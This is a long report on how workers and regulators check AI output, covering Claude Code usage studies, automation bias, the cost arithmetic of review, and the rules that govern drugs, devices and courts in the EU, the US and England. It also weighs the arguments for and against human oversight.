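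Knowledge of the subject seems to help when a task goes wrong. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with a novice and 15% of those with an expert ended in verified success, meaning there was firm evidence such as a passed test. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

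Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who knows which rules a script must apply counts as an expert even if they have never written code. This suggests a pharmacist or lawyer could direct an agent well in their own field. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. People who caught errors were therefore more likely to be rated as experts. The company also couldn't see whether anyone later used the work or found it faulty.

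### The rules workers give themselves

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They tended to hand over tasks whose results they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness", as well as boring tasks and those where quality mattered little. They kept most design decisions for themselves.

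Many said their trust had grown in stages. One engineer compared it to using Google Maps, first for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. The engineer now follows its directions, assuming it has considered all the options. Such trust is reasonable when a map has been right for years, but it is also how people come to stop checking.

The engineers disagreed about whether to use the model inside or outside their own field. Some used it for unfamiliar work because it saved the most time there. Others used it only for work they knew so that they could check the result. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

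Employees of the company that makes the model are an unusual group, but a broader survey found similar habits. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners from several countries. Respondents said they went to a model before reading the documentation or asking a colleague, and that they still verified its output. The researchers recruited mainly through an online platform and aimed to describe experiences, so the survey can't show what share of all engineers work this way.

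The two habits can undermine each other. Verification is most useful when it relies on a source independent of the model, and documentation and colleagues are two of the best. An engineer who asks the model first loses little if they still check the answer in the manual, but one who checks by asking the model again repeats the mistake of the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*. Software engineers can also run the code, an independent test that most professions lack. Some of Anthropic's staff said that junior colleagues now came to them with fewer questions, which also means senior engineers have fewer chances to notice a false assumption.

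For regulated work, the published advice comes more from consultants than from studies of staff. For *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (November 2026), O'Connell interviewed Brice Dreamer and Andy Greenberg of Eliquent Life Sciences, a consultancy for drug companies. Dreamer tells reviewers to ask whether a citation leads to a real reference, whether the reference supports the statement, and whether the requirement applies to this product and process. The last question covers the kind of error seen when legal research tools cite the wrong document.

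Evidence for these working rules is uneven:

- **Opening the cited source** has the most direct support, from the experiment with factual questions and links. But participants chose for themselves whether to click, and the study of physicians and citations showed that a source can seem to support wrong advice.
- **Staying within one's own field** fits the mammogram experiment, in which experience gave radiologists partial protection against wrong suggestions.
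- **Distrusting exact figures and names** fits the theory, which predicts more errors on rare details, but none of the experiments on workers tested whether this suspicion helps them find errors.
- **Sorting tasks by how easily one can check them** is sensible, but Anthropic's interviews show only that engineers do it. The rule also depends on knowing what a complete answer contains, which Purolea's owner did not.
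- **Asking a colleague** can bring in knowledge that the worker and the model both lack. Its value against model errors is untested too, and it is the habit that workers report giving up.

### Errors that leave no record

People may also overstate how much they check. Dreamer says that when he asks a room who has used AI at work, almost everyone raises a hand, but nobody admits to submitting the output unchecked. This is an anecdote from someone who sells advice on the subject, but surveys that ask people about their own checking share the problem. Even honest respondents can report only the errors they noticed. People also choose whether to answer a survey, so those who do may not represent the rest. In the Kenyan study, every clinician with the tool who answered the survey said that it improved care, but more than a third of those with the tool didn't answer.

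Dreamer suggests watching for a correction rate that falls to zero or a sudden drop in review time, since either could mean that reviewers have stopped checking, though it could just as well mean that the model has improved. Suppose a reviewer who used to correct eight of every 100 documents now corrects two. The reviewer is catching every error if the model now makes errors in only two documents, but is missing eight if it still makes errors in ten. The company's log shows two corrections in both cases.

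Someone has to recheck documents that the reviewer approved. If eight of the 98 approved documents contain errors, an independent check of 50 would find about four. In the Nairobi trial, physicians similarly reviewed a random sample of visits, including those where neither the clinician nor the software had identified a problem. Korom and colleagues could therefore show that a third of the treatments with a final green tick contained errors, which they could not have learned from Penda's alert logs.

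### Loss of skill

A worker who lets a model do a task for years may become less able to do it, and so less able to spot the model's mistakes. Some of Anthropic's staff feared losing the deeper knowledge needed to write and criticise code, and one said that when output comes so quickly, it gets harder to take the time to learn. Others said the model helped them learn faster and work in areas they would once have avoided. These are the opinions of people who use language models every day, but nobody tested their skills.

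Measurements from the Nairobi trial suggest that clinicians learned from the alerts. Among clinicians who could see them, the share of visits in which at least one category's first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Among the others, it stayed at 45–50%. The first check came before the clinician had received any advice on that part of the visit, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes in advance. They may also have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts, since the software checked only what they typed. The study lasted 11 weeks, and the tool was present throughout.

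For a direct test, an employer could have staff do the same kind of task unaided before they receive a model and again a year later, and compare them with colleagues who never had one. The results would probably depend on what the tool does. Penda's clinicians still had to reach their own diagnosis before the software commented on it, so they kept practising. A regulatory writer who receives a finished draft each morning practises editing, but gets much less practice in working out from scratch what the document must contain.

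## Review rules and the arithmetic of checking

Checking a model's work takes paid time, so an employer has to decide which outputs are worth the expense. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a statement in a drug company's document has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and each check costs $100. If an error would cost $50,000, the check has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 0.70 × $50,000 = $700. If an error would cost only $2,000, the expected benefit is $28, and the company loses $72 per check on average. The check breaks even when an error would cost about $7,100.

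The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by changing correct statements. If the reviewer changes 1% of them, and each mistake also costs $50,000, the expected loss is $490 per check, which reduces the net gain from $600 to $110.

Even a check that clearly pays for itself can leave many errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 statements are wrong, and a reviewer catches 140 of them and misses 60. If the review costs $1 million and each missed error costs $50,000, the company avoids $7 million in losses but still loses $3 million to the errors that remain. If the errors are spread at random, a document with 100 statements has an 87% chance of containing at least one error before review and a 45% chance afterwards.

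### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

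Some of this is a reasonable adjustment. People who seldom find anything want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, so they also raise fewer false alarms. Some of it may be haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, though Wolfe's group later found that this did not help with every kind of target. These studies all used images, and the effect may differ in size for text, because a lawyer can look up a citation but a radiologist has no reference copy of the scan.

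Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine for mistakes. She cited research showing that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Operators also lose the skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when the machine fails. Accurate language models create the same problem, because a reviewer who disagrees with a model that is usually right will often be wrong.

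Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70% to 40%. Of 10,000 statements, 50 are now wrong, and 30 of those errors survive review. That is fewer than the 60 that survived with the old model, but twice as many as if the reviewer had stayed equally alert. Each check now has an expected benefit of $100, the same as its cost. A manager could reasonably stop the reviews, and all 50 errors would then get through, almost as many as with the old model and a reviewer.

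### Which rules are in force

Most rules written for AI aren't binding yet, but older rules that make people accountable for what they sign or approve already apply to AI output.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 22 to the EU's drug manufacturing rules | Drug manufacturers | Draft of July 2025, still not final on 4 November 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI in decisions about drugs | Companies that use AI to produce evidence | Draft since January 2025 |
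| EMA and FDA principles on AI in drug development | Drug developers | Published in January 2026, not formal guidance |
| FDA paper on generative AI in medical devices | Device makers | Discussion paper, comments closed on 19 October 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Law, with obligations starting in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 21 CFR 211.22 | Quality units of US drug manufacturers | In force |
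| Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case | In force |

### Europe's draft ban in drug factories

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that factories follow to make medicines of consistent quality. EU inspectors and PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, wrote *Annex 22*, a six-page draft addition to the European version of these rules. For critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for other work if qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable.

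Two clauses apply when a model advises a human decision-maker and the company has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason. Under clause 3.3, the company should monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, it should keep records of the reviews, and it may have to review every output if the process is critical enough. These clauses apply only to the simpler models that the draft allows, but companies "may" consider the same principles for language models in non-critical work.

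Reviewing every output may still not be enough to catch an AI tool's errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from a factory's approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months' ratings then showed that one site had never received a high one, a pattern no reviewer could have seen in a single rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile," the tool rated the event low or medium, even if it should have been high. The anecdote concerns one unnamed company.

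To monitor a reviewer as clause 3.3 describes, a company must know how many errors the reviewer misses, which usually means planting some. If the reviewer finds 70 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably within 9 percentage points of 70%. With only 20 planted errors, the margin is about 20 points. Drug factories already run similar tests on staff who inspect vials by eye. Under Annex 1 of the EU rules, these inspectors requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, and they take frequent breaks.

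Industry's main objection is to the ban. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and at a February meeting trade associations asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses, subject to a robust framework for managing the risk (EMA, 2026). In April an EMA official told a conference in Copenhagen that many commenters opposed banning specific technologies (Paris, 2026, in *European GMP Regulations*).

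EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The workshop's questions, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, include how reliably guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do or output) can prevent or contain hallucinations, and how much human oversight companies would still need. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. It expects a report from the workshop but has not announced a change of policy.

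In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that the technical controls in the draft European rules suit language models badly. A company can't show that its test questions were absent from a vendor's training data, and the vendor may change the model without notice. The draft also suggests that a model should mark an outcome "undecided" when its confidence is very low, but a language model can assign a high probability to a false statement. Whether or not the ban survives, Drapeau expects the final safeguard to be a person. Companies should therefore test each reviewer on a particular task with a particular version of a system, and retest when any of these changes. The test would include finding a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

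This would measure the detection rate, which most review rules leave to chance. A tested reviewer doesn't necessarily make a language model safe for critical work, though. If the technical controls are weak, the reviewer has to catch more errors, and Drapeau concedes that automation bias makes that harder.

EMA said in February that it expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. According to Drapeau, EMA's inspectors plan to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, so publication could slip into 2027 even if they finish on time.

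### FDA's risk-based drafts

FDA's draft on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), starts with the decision to be made rather than the type of model. In its seven steps, a company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

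In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model has a strong influence on the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In the other, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume. A mistake would still be serious, but the factory also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

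The second example depends on a measurement that doesn't use the model's output. A reviewer who reads an AI-written paragraph and finds it plausible adds much less evidence, because the paragraph may have shaped their judgement. Checking the paragraph against the original data is closer to measuring the vials.

The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for efficiency, such as drafting a regulatory submission, if that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results, so many everyday uses of chatbots in drug companies may fall outside it. Existing manufacturing rules still apply to AI in production, and FDA notes that the quality unit remains ultimately responsible for the finished drug. FDA relied on the same principle in the Purolea letter.

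The guidance is still a draft, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and, as of late August, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Several officials who led FDA's work on AI have left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports concern that their departures will delay clear guidance.

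The ten principles that EMA and FDA published on 14 January 2026 are more general. *New principles agreed for use of AI in drug development* (O'Shea, 2026) summarises them as calling for validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to the risk. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal industry guidance. More detail should follow in Europe, where EMA aims to finish guidance on clinical development in 2027 and to consult on draft guidance on drug safety monitoring that spring (EMA, 2026).

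For medical devices, FDA has so far only asked questions. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (18 August 2026) states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper rates risk by the device's autonomy, from giving information to acting fully on its own, and by the harm from relying on a wrong output. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. The tests under discussion include clinicians' judgements of the output and prospective studies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

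It is hard to decide how much a human reviewer should lower a device's risk rating. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks FDA to consider whether there is a reviewer, and how qualified that reviewer is, when it rates the harm. FDA has already relaxed its oversight of some tools whose output clinicians can independently review, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. This is sensible if clinicians catch the errors, but doctors in the CORA experiment gave up some right answers when CORA's advice was wrong, even though they could read the cited passages. A lower risk rating should therefore depend on the measured share of errors that reviewers catch rather than on their job titles.

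### The EU AI Act and the courts

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

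These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients or help judges research the law, but not lawyers' research tools. Annex I includes medical devices. Most uses of AI in developing and making medicines will fall outside the high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

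Article 14 treats awareness as a way to reduce automation bias. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt this, because flawed advice misled doctors despite their training.

The main rule in American federal courts, Rule 11, long predates chatbots. Whoever signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* used this rule to fine the lawyers. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked any AI-generated text against a reliable source. Other judges issued their own orders. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

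The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers do this, because guidance alone had not been enough.

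The duty to check citations predates every case in Charlotin's database, so it doesn't prevent all such errors. The database can't show how many errors the duty has prevented. A duty works best where the check is quick and conclusive, such as looking up whether a case exists. It helps less when a lawyer has read the right statute but doesn't know about an exception in a later section.

### The case for and against human review

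Making one person answerable gives them a reason to check and gives a harmed patient or client someone to hold responsible. Review also catches errors. In the children's emergency department, doctors removed most of the unsupported additions from AI-assisted documents.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green makes the strongest case against relying on human oversight. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies, compared them with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool, and they shift blame from the managers and vendors who chose the tool to the employee who works with it.

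In the example of 10,000 statements, both sides can be right. Review cuts the errors from 200 to 60, a large benefit. But suppose the staff would have made only 40 errors writing the statements themselves. If managers adopted the model because they expected the reviewer to make it safe, their decision added 20 errors, and the reviewer is answerable for all 60.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the reviewer can check the answer. Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores, such as predictions of whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an official can't look up the answer. The objection is weaker when the reviewer has a reference, as when a pharmacist compares a dose with the drug label. It applies fully to missing requirements and to judgements with no reference answer.

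Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would review both before adoption. Private companies could do much of this without a public vote by measuring how many errors their staff make without the model and how many of the model's errors they miss when reviewing its output. Clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22 would similarly require a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of that process.

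### Alternatives to a single reviewer

Automated citation checks are cheap enough to run on every statement. Suppose 40 of the 200 errors are invented sources and software catches 95% of them. Even if each error costs only $2,000, the software check saves $7.60 per statement and costs a few cents, while a human check would lose money. The software would leave 162 errors, including real sources that don't support the claim. Those are harder for the human reviewer to find, and the reviewer may look less carefully after seeing that every citation passed.

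**A second reviewer** who also catches 70% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce the 60 remaining errors to 18. In practice, the two are likely to miss some of the same errors. If nobody could find 30 of the 60 by reading the document, an equally skilled second reviewer would catch about 25 of the other 30, leaving 35. At $50,000 per error, this second check is worth about $124 per statement, barely more than the $100 it costs. Each reviewer may also rely on the other, as the reviewers of the Deloitte report could. It helps to give the second reviewer a different job, such as starting from the list of requirements instead of the finished text. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the EU AI Act will require two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, once the Act's postponed high-risk rules apply.

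**Sampling by risk** concentrates the work where errors are expensive. Suppose an error would cost $50,000 in 1,000 of the statements and $2,000 in the other 9,000:

| What the company checks | Cost of checking | Losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 statements | $1,000,000 | $952,000 | −$48,000 |
| Only the 1,000 high-cost statements | $100,000 | $700,000 | +$600,000 |

In return, the company accepts about 180 minor errors. It would still need to check a small random sample of the 9,000 to see whether the error rate is rising or whether some errors matter more than expected. It should also look at results by site or product over several months, which is how Bhandari's client found its problem. The method depends on sorting the statements correctly. If the model does the sorting, it can rate a serious matter as low risk, and the reviewer may not see it.

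**Banning a use** removes the model's errors from that task along with any benefit. It makes sense where mistakes are severe and a reviewer is unlikely to find them, which may be true of some decisions in drug manufacturing. A ban can do harm if people working without the model make more mistakes than the model and a reviewer would, which the London comparison of discharge summaries suggests is possible. Bans are also hard to enforce when AI answers appear in ordinary search results, as an English prosecutor discovered. A narrow ban on named decisions, such as releasing a batch of medicine, is easier to enforce because a company can control who makes the decision and what evidence they use.
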